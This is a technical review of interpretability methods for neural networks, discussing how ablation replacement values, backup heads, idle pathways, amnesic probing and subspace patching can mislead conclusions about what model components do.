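A study of a biological model shows how many questions a null result can leave unanswered. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) examined Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of millions of cells. Biologists hope that its attention from one gene to another reveals which genes regulate which. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory links, then ablated the top heads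 and measured how well attention predicted which genes' activity would change when researchers suppressed another gene. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Heads removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 10 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 at random | 0.697 |

Removing top-ranked heads never caused a statistically significant loss, but removing 20 random heads did. Kendiukhov also checked that the ablations had taken effect, and found that they changed the model's internal activations. Ablating top-ranked heads disturbed the model's output 23 times as much as ablating the same number of random heads. He concludes that the signal is spread redundantly across the network.

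The results do show that the score does not detectably depend on these 50 heads. Redundancy is one possible reason, but demonstrating it would require removing the heads together with any components that compensate for them and finding a loss, which Kendiukhov did not do. The score did fall in the random control, but only by 0.007, or about 3% of the distance from guessing to the intact score. The prediction task may also depend little on regulation. How much a gene's activity varies between cells predicted the affected genes with a score of 0.881, without any neural network.

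Some of the null results may have a simpler explanation. The intact score of 0.704 equals the score Kendiukhov reports for attention in layer 13. If he also used that layer's attention to compute the scores in the ablation experiment, removing heads in layer 14 could not have changed them, because later layers do not affect earlier ones. Consistent with this, the score stayed exactly at baseline when all the heads in layer 14 were removed, and when the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, which act after layer 13's attention, were disabled. The heads that best match known regulation also tend to be in late layers, whereas the random heads come from the whole network, so removing random heads would have had more opportunity to affect the score. Checking that an ablation changes the model's activations is not enough if those changes cannot affect the score.

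### Ablating again after the first heads are gone

Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the name movers and seeing what changed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general method. It ablates each candidate head once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of primary heads, then ranks the candidates by how much the effect of ablating them grows. With 141 candidates, this takes 284 evaluations, whereas testing every possible subset of heads would take 2¹⁴⁴.

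They also prove that the second round is sometimes unavoidable. Let *q* be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are not, let *b* be the activation of a backup, which is normally 1, and let the output be

$$q + (1-q)\,b$$

When *q* = 1, the output is 1 whatever *b* is. Ablating the backup then changes nothing, and the output's gradient with respect to *b* is zero, as it would be for a head with no connection to the task. When *q* = 0, the output equals *b*, and ablating the backup eliminates that output. Measuring heads one at a time in the intact model therefore cannot distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant head, however precise the measurements are.

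When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers on the name task, the logit difference on their prompts fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time (chance is 50%), compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation and 77% for the best measure that used only the model without its name movers. The method does better because it compares the model with and without its name movers, which filters out heads that were already important before the removal.

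The backup heads matter more after the loss of the name movers in particular, not after any sufficiently severe damage. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those most like the name movers in depth and in the damage they caused. Removing these sets instead ranked the known backups correctly only 40% of the time. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for a vision model, where compensation depended on what the ablated block had computed and not on the size of the disturbance. LayerNorm is not the main cause of the backups' growth either, since they kept about 80% of it when Gong and colleagues held LayerNorm's scaling factors at their normal values.

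Growth in a head's effect does not prove that the head carries out the repair. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the eight known backups at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. If nothing else had responded, preventing the backups' contribution from rising by 1.11 should have lowered the difference by about 1.11, so other components probably made up for part of this loss as well.

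Which heads count as backups also depends on the measurement. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups most like name movers had about the same ablation effect whether or not the name movers were present. The effect of another backup, head 10.2, rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were absent. They measured only the logit difference, while Gong and colleagues ranked heads by changes across the model's whole output. The three heads may also compensate for one another, in which case ablating them one at a time would hide any increase in their effects.

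The method needs a set of primary heads to start from, and its results are weaker where nobody has mapped the circuit by hand. Gong and colleagues tested it on 12 more sets of heads, using the freezing test to measure how much repair each candidate did. The method's ranking correlated positively with this measure for 11 of the 12 sets, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

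## A true-or-false task and the choice of replacement value

Ahmad and colleagues think compensation is already present before any damage. To test this, they changed the strength of a neuron's signal in steps instead of deleting it. Their scale also shows what the standard ablations do to a network.

Ahmad and colleagues had language models judge whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs worded identically except for the fact asserted. They tested four open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly. They measured performance by the margin, a logit difference averaged over several spellings of "true" and "false".

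One neuron in Llama, and two in each of the other models, accounted for 53% to 57% of the margin. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. They measured this share by giving the core its activation from the partner statement, which reverses its signal instead of removing it. Suppose the core supplies a fraction *s* of the margin and everything else supplies 1 − *s*. Reversing the core leaves 1 − 2*s*, so if 47% of the margin remains, *s* is about 0.27. If the response is linear, removing the core's signal would reduce the margin by only about a quarter. Even with the core reversed, the average margin still favoured the right answer in all four models.

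### A scale for ablations

Let *a*(*x*) be a core neuron's activation on one statement and *a*(*x*′) its activation on the partner. Their midpoint and contrast are

$$m = \frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2}, \qquad D = a(x') - a(x)$$

The normal activation is half a contrast to one side of the midpoint, *m* − *D*/2, and the partner's is half a contrast to the other, *m* + *D*/2. Any replacement value *v* lies somewhere on the same line, so one can write it as *v* = *m* − *λD*/2. Solving for *λ* gives what Ahmad and colleagues call the dose:

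$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{D}$$

A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal signal, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. At 0, the neuron carries no information about which of the two statements the model is reading.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so *m* = 2. For the true statement, *D* = −2, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of 2(2 − 0)/(−2) = −2. Zero ablation therefore replaces the signal with the opposite signal at double strength, rather than removing it. For the false statement, *D* = +2, so the same ablation gives a dose of +2, which is twice the normal signal.

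Now suppose the margin for the right answer is 1.5 + *λ*:

| Neuron's activation | Margin on the true statement | Margin on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Zero | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| Midpoint (2) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Partner's value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the neuron at zero, the model gets true statements wrong and false ones right. A researcher might conclude that the neuron is specialised for recognising truths. With the neuron at 2, the model makes no errors, and the two kinds of statement suffer equally. The dissociation comes entirely from the choice of zero. (The example assumes that the response stays linear outside the range from −1 to 1. Ahmad and colleagues found that it tends to level off there, so the real damage could be smaller.)

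Every constant other than the midpoint has this problem to some degree. Its dose on the true statement is always the negative of its dose on the false one, so it strengthens the signal for one answer and weakens it for the other. Zero is the midpoint only by chance, and it rarely was for the core neurons.

Mean ablation gives an average dose of 0 if the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements. If three quarters of the statements are true, the average dose is +0.5 on true statements and −0.5 on false ones, which could again produce a spurious selective loss.

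Even a balanced set gives some pairs an extreme dose, because the formula divides by the pair's contrast. If a neuron's mean is 2 and its activations on some pair are 2.6 and 2.4, mean ablation gives the first statement a dose of −5. The largest dose Ahmad and colleagues recorded for mean ablation was 5.1 in magnitude. A large dose means a large change relative to the pair's contrast, but the resulting activation may be ordinary. In the example, the neuron only moves from 2.6 to its average value of 2.

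The spread of doses also differs between components of the same circuit. When Ahmad and colleagues applied mean ablation to two of GPT-2 Small's name mover heads, the median dose was close to 0 for both, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 in 40% of pairs for one head and 8% for the other.

In resample ablation, the dose depends largely on which donor prompt is drawn at random. If the replacement comes from another true-or-false prompt, a donor of the same kind gives a dose near 1 and changes little, while a donor of the opposite kind gives a dose near −1. The average dose may therefore be close to 0 even though few individual trials have a dose near 0.

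### Counterweights

To study compensation, Ahmad and colleagues chose directions in later layers whose weights raise or lower the logits of words about truth and falsity. They made the selection before running any doses. They then set the core to a given dose and measured how much of the margin disappeared when a later direction took its value from the partner statement. For direction *r*, this contribution roughly followed a straight line:

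$$E_r(\lambda) = b_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The baseline *b* is what the direction contributes independently of the core, and the slope *γ* shows how it responds to the core's signal. Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Sixteen of these had positive slopes and are "relays" that pass on the core's signal. The other 52 had negative slopes, and Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights.

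One counterweight in Gemma is a neuron that raises the logit of "wrong". In the intact model, it reduced the margin by an average of 1.07. According to the fitted line, it would still reduce the margin by about 0.2 with the core's signal removed. With the signal reversed, it increased the margin by 0.54. Ahmad and colleagues explain that the neuron always opposes the core, so its effect on the margin shrinks when the core's signal shrinks and changes sign when the signal reverses. This explanation is simpler than the one suggested by the first and last figures alone, that the neuron had started to compensate for the damaged core.

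This generalises what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure, in which neurons that normally counteract a head stop doing so when the head is ablated. If these neurons always cancel 70% of the head's contribution, ablating the head removes only the remaining 30%. That small effect correctly measures the net difference the head made in the intact network.

A graded response counts against the idea that compensation switches on at some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the response at 0.5 and −0.5. The median error at these two doses was 9% of the direction's range. A quadratic curve predicted these points better, so the response is smooth and nearly linear.

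Each point is also an average over hundreds of pairs, so the average would rise gradually even if a direction switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair. Plotting each pair's response separately would show whether this happens.

### Opposition or a dormant backup

A direction can have a negative slope without having opposed the core in the intact model. Gong and colleagues describe a perfectly dormant backup *b*, where the output is *q* + (1 − *q*)*b* and *b* is normally 1. As the primary signal *q* falls from 1 to 0, the backup's contribution, 1 − *q*, rises linearly from 0 to 1. On the dose scale the backup would have a negative slope and count as a counterweight, even though it never opposed anything.

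The two cases differ in the intact model, where an opponent's contribution is negative and a dormant backup's is zero. The counterweight that Ahmad and colleagues feature in each model reduces the intact margin, but some of the others do not. One neuron in Mistral has a baseline of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so the line gives it a contribution of 0.002 in the intact model and 0.095 once the core's signal is gone, just as it would for a dormant backup. Another Mistral direction has a negative slope but adds about 0.22 to the intact margin, so it already helps and would help more without the core. Existing opposition therefore explains some of the 52 counterweights better than others.

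The same question arises in the name task, where Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal from the two name movers in layer 9 and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven responded almost linearly, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, which was seven times as steep as the next. This fits the earlier evidence that the head suppresses whatever name the model is about to predict.

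Five of the other six are backup name movers. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backup role reported for these five is the release of a coupling already active in the intact model. But Gong and colleagues found that the known backups together made a positive direct contribution before any ablation. This suggests that the backups already help and that the name movers limit how much, although Ahmad and colleagues measured something slightly different from a direct contribution. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out components in other settings that are inactive until an ablation switches them on.

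Their results are also weak evidence about the share of self-repair that comes from LayerNorm. Rescaling the running vector cannot turn opposition into support, and it explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three directions they checked. But they swapped signals instead of deleting components, so the vector would not be expected to shrink. They say that this check doesn't apply to ablations that delete components. Rushing and Nanda's rough figure of 30% for LayerNorm could therefore still be right.

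Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair varied so much from token to token that they doubted it had a single mechanism. The variation may come from differences in dose between tokens, because a fixed slope would produce different amounts of repair at different doses. We don't yet know whether this explains the variation in ordinary text, since Ahmad and colleagues measured the four larger models on one task, at one answer position, and only for directions connected with words about truth.

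### States that no input produces

The dose scale describes one neuron at a time, but values that are each normal for their own neuron can be abnormal in combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose that for inputs of one class, the activations of two units fill a disc of radius *r* centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the disc because it is √2 *r* from the centre. Something similar happens for every shape except a box with its sides parallel to the axes. In trained models, they found that three common kinds of intervention pushed activations outside their normal distribution.

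Shifting activations is often harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix *W*, and the intervention adds a vector **v** for which *W***v** = 0, that layer's output does not change. If later layers use only an activation's sign, changing only its magnitude has no effect either.

An intervention is dangerous when it activates a pathway that normal inputs don't activate. In an example from Grant and colleagues, one hidden unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄). Class A inputs give (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B inputs give (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), so the unit always outputs 0. Adding the average difference between the classes (A minus B) to the first class B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit's output to 0.5. The network then outputs "A", as the experimenter intended, but entirely because of a unit that plays no part in recognising A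 normally.

An idle pathway can also produce a selective deficit. Suppose task X depends on a unit *p* and task Y on a unit *q*, which are each either 0 or 1, while two other units, *c*₁ and *c*₂, always equal 1. Let

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(p - c_1), \qquad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(q - c_2)$$

and let the outputs for the two tasks be *p* − 2*z*₁ and *q* − 2*z*₂. On normal inputs *z*₁ and *z*₂ are always 0, so the outputs are simply *p* and *q*.

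Setting *c*₁ to zero makes *z*₁ equal to *p*, so the output for task X is −1 when it should be 1, while task Y is unaffected. Setting *c*₂ to zero disrupts task Y and leaves task X unaffected. The result is a perfect double dissociation, even though both units are constant and so carry no information about any input. Mean ablation would leave both at 1 and have no effect. The effect of setting *c*₁ to zero is real, because the network depends on *c*₁ not falling to zero, but *c*₁ does not perform task X.

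Unnatural states can also make a task look spared when it isn't. Grant and colleagues extended their example with a context value that can push the network towards a third answer, C. Normal inputs produce C only when the context value is above 1, but one altered input produces it at 0.75 and above. An experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would see no difference.

Grant and colleagues have no general method for separating harmful cases from harmless ones, and they stress that whether a case is harmful depends on the claim being made. An idle pathway matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how the network normally produces its output, but it may not matter to someone who wants to show only that a certain intervention can control that output.

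### Pathways planted on purpose

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested methods for detecting the harmful cases. They added idle pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each added unit had a threshold just above the highest value its input reached on any test prompt, so the models' decisions on those prompts stayed the same. They then intervened to reverse a model's choice between a singular and a plural verb, or between "he" and "she", and switched the added units off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

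Each detector's score is how often it ranked a success through a planted pathway above a genuine one, where guessing gives 0.5. The obvious detector measures how far the altered activations lie from normal ones. On the pronoun task, two versions scored between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing, so checking that an altered activation looks typical is a poor safeguard. The activations that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal, perhaps because a small change was enough to trigger the pathway.

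Liu and Chen's own detector reruns the model while keeping every later-layer neuron it monitors within the range seen in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The detector scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway drove neurons outside their usual range. In the small network above, the same approach would reveal the false deficit, because holding *z*₁ at its normal value of 0 would restore task X.

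The scores are high partly because the detector looks for exactly what these pathways do. In a harder version, Liu and Chen spread the pathway over 128 neurons and kept each neuron's activity within its normal range, so that only the combination was unnatural. The detector then scored just 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. A variant that compares whole patterns of activity did better in most cases, but scored close to chance on the pronoun task in GPT-2 and Qwen.

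In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range activity. This is only limited reassurance, because the same criterion detected 80% to 94% of the easier planted cases but no more than 2.6% of the harder ones. In addition, Liu and Chen studied interventions that insert the opposite answer, not zero or mean ablation. It is still unknown how often an ablation deficit in a real model comes from an idle pathway.

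Searching for an effective intervention makes the problem worse. Distributed alignment search learns which direction to replace to change the answer. When the planted pathways were of the easier kind, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied on them. The dispute over subspace patching is partly about how often unmodified networks contain such pathways. Liu and Chen found possible cases in Qwen. After they barred the search from the most obvious directions, 49 of its 154 successes on the verb task depended on out-of-range activity.

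### The least damaging constant

Li and Janson also search for a replacement value, but they look for the one that does the least damage. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces component *A* with the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x,a),\ M(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $M_A(x,a)$ is the model's output when the component is set to *a*, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far this is from the intact output. No formula gives the best constant, so *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate examples no longer improves.

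No input-independent replacement does less damage than the best constant. Let *g*(*a*) be the expected loss when the replacement is the constant *a*. If a method draws its replacement at random, independently of the input, its expected loss is an average of *g* over the values drawn, which cannot be lower than the minimum of *g*. Zero and mean ablation each use a single constant, so their expected loss cannot be lower than the minimum either. Since all these methods delete the same information, any damage beyond the minimum must come from spoofing.

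That extra damage can account for most of the loss measured in an ablation. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, for the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 33% of the loss from mean ablation, 18% of the loss from resampling and 11% of the loss from zeroing. So nearly nine tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from the choice of zero as the replacement value.

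In the true-or-false example, the best constant is the midpoint if both kinds of statement are equally common. Moving away from it lowers the loss on one kind but, with the usual loss functions, raises it by more on the other. If 90% of the statements were true, the best constant would move towards 3, which would reduce accuracy on the false ones. Optimal ablation can therefore also create a selective loss when the data are unbalanced.

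Optimal ablation measures how well the rest of the network can do when the component is replaced with the most helpful fixed value. The search for that value might find one that activates an idle pathway that happens to help, which would make the component look less important than it is. Li and Janson do not report this happening.

Li and Janson fit the replacement constant to one task at a time. A researcher who fits one constant for task X and another for task Y is testing two differently damaged networks, so the results cannot show a dissociation. Fitting a single constant to both tasks together would avoid this problem.

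### Choosing a replacement value

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* argues that the type of ablation determines the task one is asking a circuit to perform. The same applies to single components. The table uses the example neuron, with activations of 3 and 1, and assumes a balanced dataset in which every pair looks like this one:

| Replacement | What the experiment tests | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
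|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Performance when the neuron outputs nothing | −2 | +2 |
| Mean | Performance when it always has its average output | 0 | 0 |
| Resample | Performance when its output comes from a random input | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 |
| Counterfactual | Performance when it signals the opposite answer | −1 | −1 |
| Optimal constant | The best performance possible with a fixed output | 0 | 0 |

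Zero is the natural choice for permanently deleting the neuron from the network. It is a weaker choice for finding out what information the neuron supplied because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a component.

The mean can also be a value the neuron never takes. For example, a neuron that is at 0 on 95% of inputs and at 10 on the rest has a mean of 0.5. Pochinkov (2024) proposes using a neuron's most common activation instead, which here would be 0. In the true-or-false example, though, the most common activation could be 3 or 1, and either would bias the model towards one answer.

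The choice of replacement value sometimes makes little difference. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation in language models across grammatical phenomena. The losses from the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in five model families, but only 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations were very close to zero in the five families, but often not in GPT-2. When the mean is almost zero, the two ablations are nearly the same intervention, so their agreement adds little evidence that a result is robust.

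The choice of replacement value can also matter for one analysis but not another. When Gong and colleagues looked for backup heads, replacing with the mean instead of zero raised the score of single ablation from 0.60 to 0.75, but their own two-round method scored at least 0.94 with all four replacements they tried.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a selective loss that persisted when the replacement value changed. Zeroing five attention heads in a Llama model reduced performance by 40.6% on school mathematics problems, 60.2% on arithmetic and 1.0% on general tasks. With mean ablation, the losses were 36.3%, 55.4% and 1.0%. The use of zero therefore doesn't explain the pattern by itself, unless these heads' average outputs are close to zero. Resampling would be a more demanding check because it would also vary the heads' output from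 one trial to the next.

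## Sentiment and grammar: removing a neuron or a direction

A good replacement value doesn't help if the experimenter removes the wrong thing. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) described a "sentiment neuron" in a recurrent network, which reads text step by step and carries a running state forward. They trained the network only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, yet one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. A threshold on this unit alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used every unit. When they fixed the unit at a high or low value, the network wrote mostly positive or mostly negative reviews.

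Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the sentiment neuron. A sentiment classifier using the remaining units did almost as well as before, and sometimes better. A classifier using 100 randomly chosen units outperformed the sentiment neuron alone.

These results show that other units also carry information about sentiment, but the network may still need the neuron, because an outside classifier can use information that the network ignores. If many units carry sentiment, a better target than a single neuron is the direction, or set of directions, along which the whole layer varies with sentiment. Projecting out those directions removes the information from all the units at once.

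### Removing a grammatical property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this for grammar, using the iterative nullspace projection described earlier. They studied BERT, a language model that learns by predicting words hidden from it in a sentence. For a property such as part of speech, the method has five steps:

1. Collect BERT's final-layer activations for many words, each labelled with its part of speech.
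2. Train a linear classifier, or probe, to read the label off the activations.
3. Project out the directions the classifier uses. If *W* holds its weights, the projection *P* satisfies *WP***h** = 0 for every activation vector **h**.
4. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until it does no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label.
5. Pass the cleaned activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

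A classifier for 12 parts of speech has 12 sets of weights, so 20 rounds remove 240 directions. Losing that many directions could hurt a model whatever they represent. As a control, Elazar and colleagues therefore removed equally many random directions. With the word to be predicted hidden, the intact model was right 57.0% of the time on the text used for the first three properties below and 57.7% on the text used for the others:

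| Property | Classifier accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without random directions | Word accuracy without the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 71.2% | 820 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 78.3% | 675 | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 84.4% | 240 | 54.6% | 33.3% |
| Type of named entity | 90.7% | 95 | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 35 | 57.5% | 56.9% |
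| End of a phrase | 83.2% | 52 | 57.3% | 56.2% |

The clearest result came from removing the directions for the 12 parts of speech, which lowered accuracy by 23.7 points, compared with 2.4 for random directions. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In one sentence the model replaced "and" with "rotate". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb for 3,982, up from 200 before the removal. This is the kind of mistake to expect from a model that has lost information about which part of speech comes next, so the errors are better evidence of what these directions do than the overall loss is.

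The experiment does not show whether BERT uses grammatical relations. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so the 820 directions counted as removed include some that earlier rounds had already removed, and almost nothing was left for the model to use. In a version where BERT could see the word it had to predict, removing 738 directions reduced accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%, but removing random directions reduced it nearly as far, to 12.3%. Elazar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that grammatical relations are important for word prediction.

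The random control is also incomplete because it matches the number of directions removed but not how much the activations vary along them. Removing the directions chosen by a classifier could disturb the layer more simply because its activations vary more along them.

### Readable information and used information

In the version with visible words, classifiers found the starts and ends of phrases with 85% and 83% accuracy, but removing this information slightly improved word prediction. This is a convincing example of information that a probe can read but the rest of the model doesn't use, though it applies only to the final layer. When Elazar and colleagues removed phrase boundaries from earlier layers, with the word hidden, the damage was greatest around the middle of the network.

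They also claim more broadly that how easily a probe can read a property does not predict how much the model uses it. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was close to zero (0.085). But six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well, and the result depends on how one measures readability. Probes scored highest on named entities, at 93.5%, but always guessing the most common label would have scored 86.1%. Ranking the properties by how far the probe beats such guessing raises the correlation to 0.77. The result for phrase boundaries is therefore better evidence for the claim than the correlation is.

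### A shared direction and a single feature

In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) compared removing a unit with removing a direction in a 125-million-parameter language model, where some units compute explicit combinations such as "A and not B". One unit in the first layer distinguished function words like "the" from content words. Ablating it changed the model's loss by less than 0.001 nats, equivalent to a change of about 0.1% in the probability of the right word. Projecting the axis separating these two classes of words out of the layer's output did 148 times as much damage as projecting out a random direction.

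Oskin concludes that redundant networks should be studied by ablating directions, because ablating units understates the importance of what they represent. The contrast supports this, but a ratio of 148 is hard to interpret without the absolute losses. Activations normally vary very little along a random direction in 768 dimensions, and they may vary a lot along the axis between function and content words. The damage was also only 1.6 times as great at function words, so it was less specific than the ratio might suggest.

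Removing a learned feature can be much more specific. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 Small's activations in the name task that Wang and colleagues studied. For each of 16 names, Munigety found a feature that was strongly active when that name was the answer and much less active when it was the repeated name. Munigety then ablated ten of these features one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution from the activations. On average, this lowered the logit difference by 0.67 when the feature's own name was the answer and had almost no effect otherwise.

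The model still gave the right answer nearly every time, because its average lead had started at 3.71. Removing 15 features together reduced that lead to 3.33 and accuracy from 100% to 98.4%. Munigety attributes this to redundant pathways. But each sentence has only one right answer, so if the 15 features respond to different names, removing them all takes away only one that matters for a given sentence. Testing for redundancy would require removing every feature that responds to the same name.

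A feature can also stay reliably active while its effect shrinks. When Munigety reworded the sentences ("it was John who handed a pen to"), the features were still strongly active for their names, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 in this comparison. For the name "Sid", it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. Checking that a feature still detects its name in new text is therefore not enough to show that the model still relies on it there.

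### Removing more than the target

Removing a direction also weakens any other feature whose direction overlaps with it, as in the hand-worked triangle, and amnesic probing can remove a feature that is only correlated with the target in the data. Suppose a network stores two properties, Z and U, on perpendicular axes. Each is true half the time, and they agree in 90% of sentences. Projecting out Z's axis leaves U intact, but a classifier can still predict Z from U with 90% accuracy, so the method also removes U's axis. If the network uses U and ignores Z, its performance falls and the experimenter wrongly concludes that it used Z. Removing random directions would not reveal the mistake, because that would hardly affect U.

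Elazar and colleagues tried to check for this by giving the model the true label as an extra input and retraining its word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that label is enough to explain the damage. With the 12 parts of speech, accuracy rose to 66.5%, well above the original 57.0%. The label must therefore have given the model new information, which could have masked other losses. With grammatical relations, accuracy reached only 20.5%, so the model was missing much more than the label.

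The method can also remove too little, because it targets only what a linear classifier can read. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from each of the first seven layers in turn, with the word visible to the model. Probes on later layers could still identify the part of speech, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal.

### A direction made of two parts

A direction can also have a large effect although neither of its parts matters in normal operation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this for subspace patching, the counterfactual replacement of a single direction. To copy the value along a direction **v** from input A into a run on input B, one computes

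$$\mathbf{h}_B' = \mathbf{h}_B + (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}_A - \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}_B)\,\mathbf{v}$$

Replacing **v**·**h**_A with zero turns this into the projection used for ablation. For the patch to change the output as intended, activations along **v** must differ between the two inputs, and changing them must be able to affect the output. Makelov and colleagues point out that these two properties can come from unrelated directions:

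$$\mathbf{v} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(\mathbf{v}_{\text{disconnected}} + \mathbf{v}_{\text{dormant}}\right)$$

The activation along the disconnected direction differs between inputs A and B, but it doesn't affect any later component. The activation along the dormant direction is the same for both inputs, but changing it would change the output. If A and B differ by *δ* along the disconnected direction, the patch adds *δ*/2 along each direction. The change along the disconnected direction has no effect, but the change along the dormant direction activates a pathway that is normally idle.

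Their toy network turns an input *x* into three activations, **h** = (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which equals *x*. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the input to the output. Suppose we patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1. The activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5, the same as if we had copied the third unit's activation.

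Ablation is just as misleading here. If we project out the same direction when *x* = 1, the activations become (0.5, −0.5, 1) and the output is 0. Removing this direction eliminates the function, even though setting either of the first two units to zero doesn't change the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. On the name task, some heads send a signal about which name came first, and the name movers in later layers read it. Between them lies an MLP layer that, taken as a whole, contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 neurons but passes only 768 numbers on, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are invisible to the rest of the model. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to learn a direction for the order of the names, both in this layer and in the running vector. They then patched from sentences with the names in the opposite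 order:

| Part replaced | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its visible part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the running vector | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part visible to the name movers | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole running vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the invisible part of the MLP direction eliminates most of its effect, and replacing the entire layer slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues therefore call this direction an illusion but consider the one in the running vector genuine. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that training did not build this pathway for the task.

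### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop distributed alignment search, first object to the test that compares a direction with its visible part. In the toy network, the visible part of the third unit's direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along it from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so four fifths of the effect is lost. The test would therefore reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine.

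This calculation leaves the visible part with a length of about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. Rescaling gives the vector (0, 2, 1)/√5. Patching along it gives activations of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, which is the full effect, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the problem worse. But the illusory direction passes the rescaled test too. The toy network's single output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, so both visible parts rescale to the same vector. In this network, the test either rejects the genuine direction or accepts the illusory one. This doesn't show that the test fails in GPT-2's MLP, which has hundreds of visible directions.

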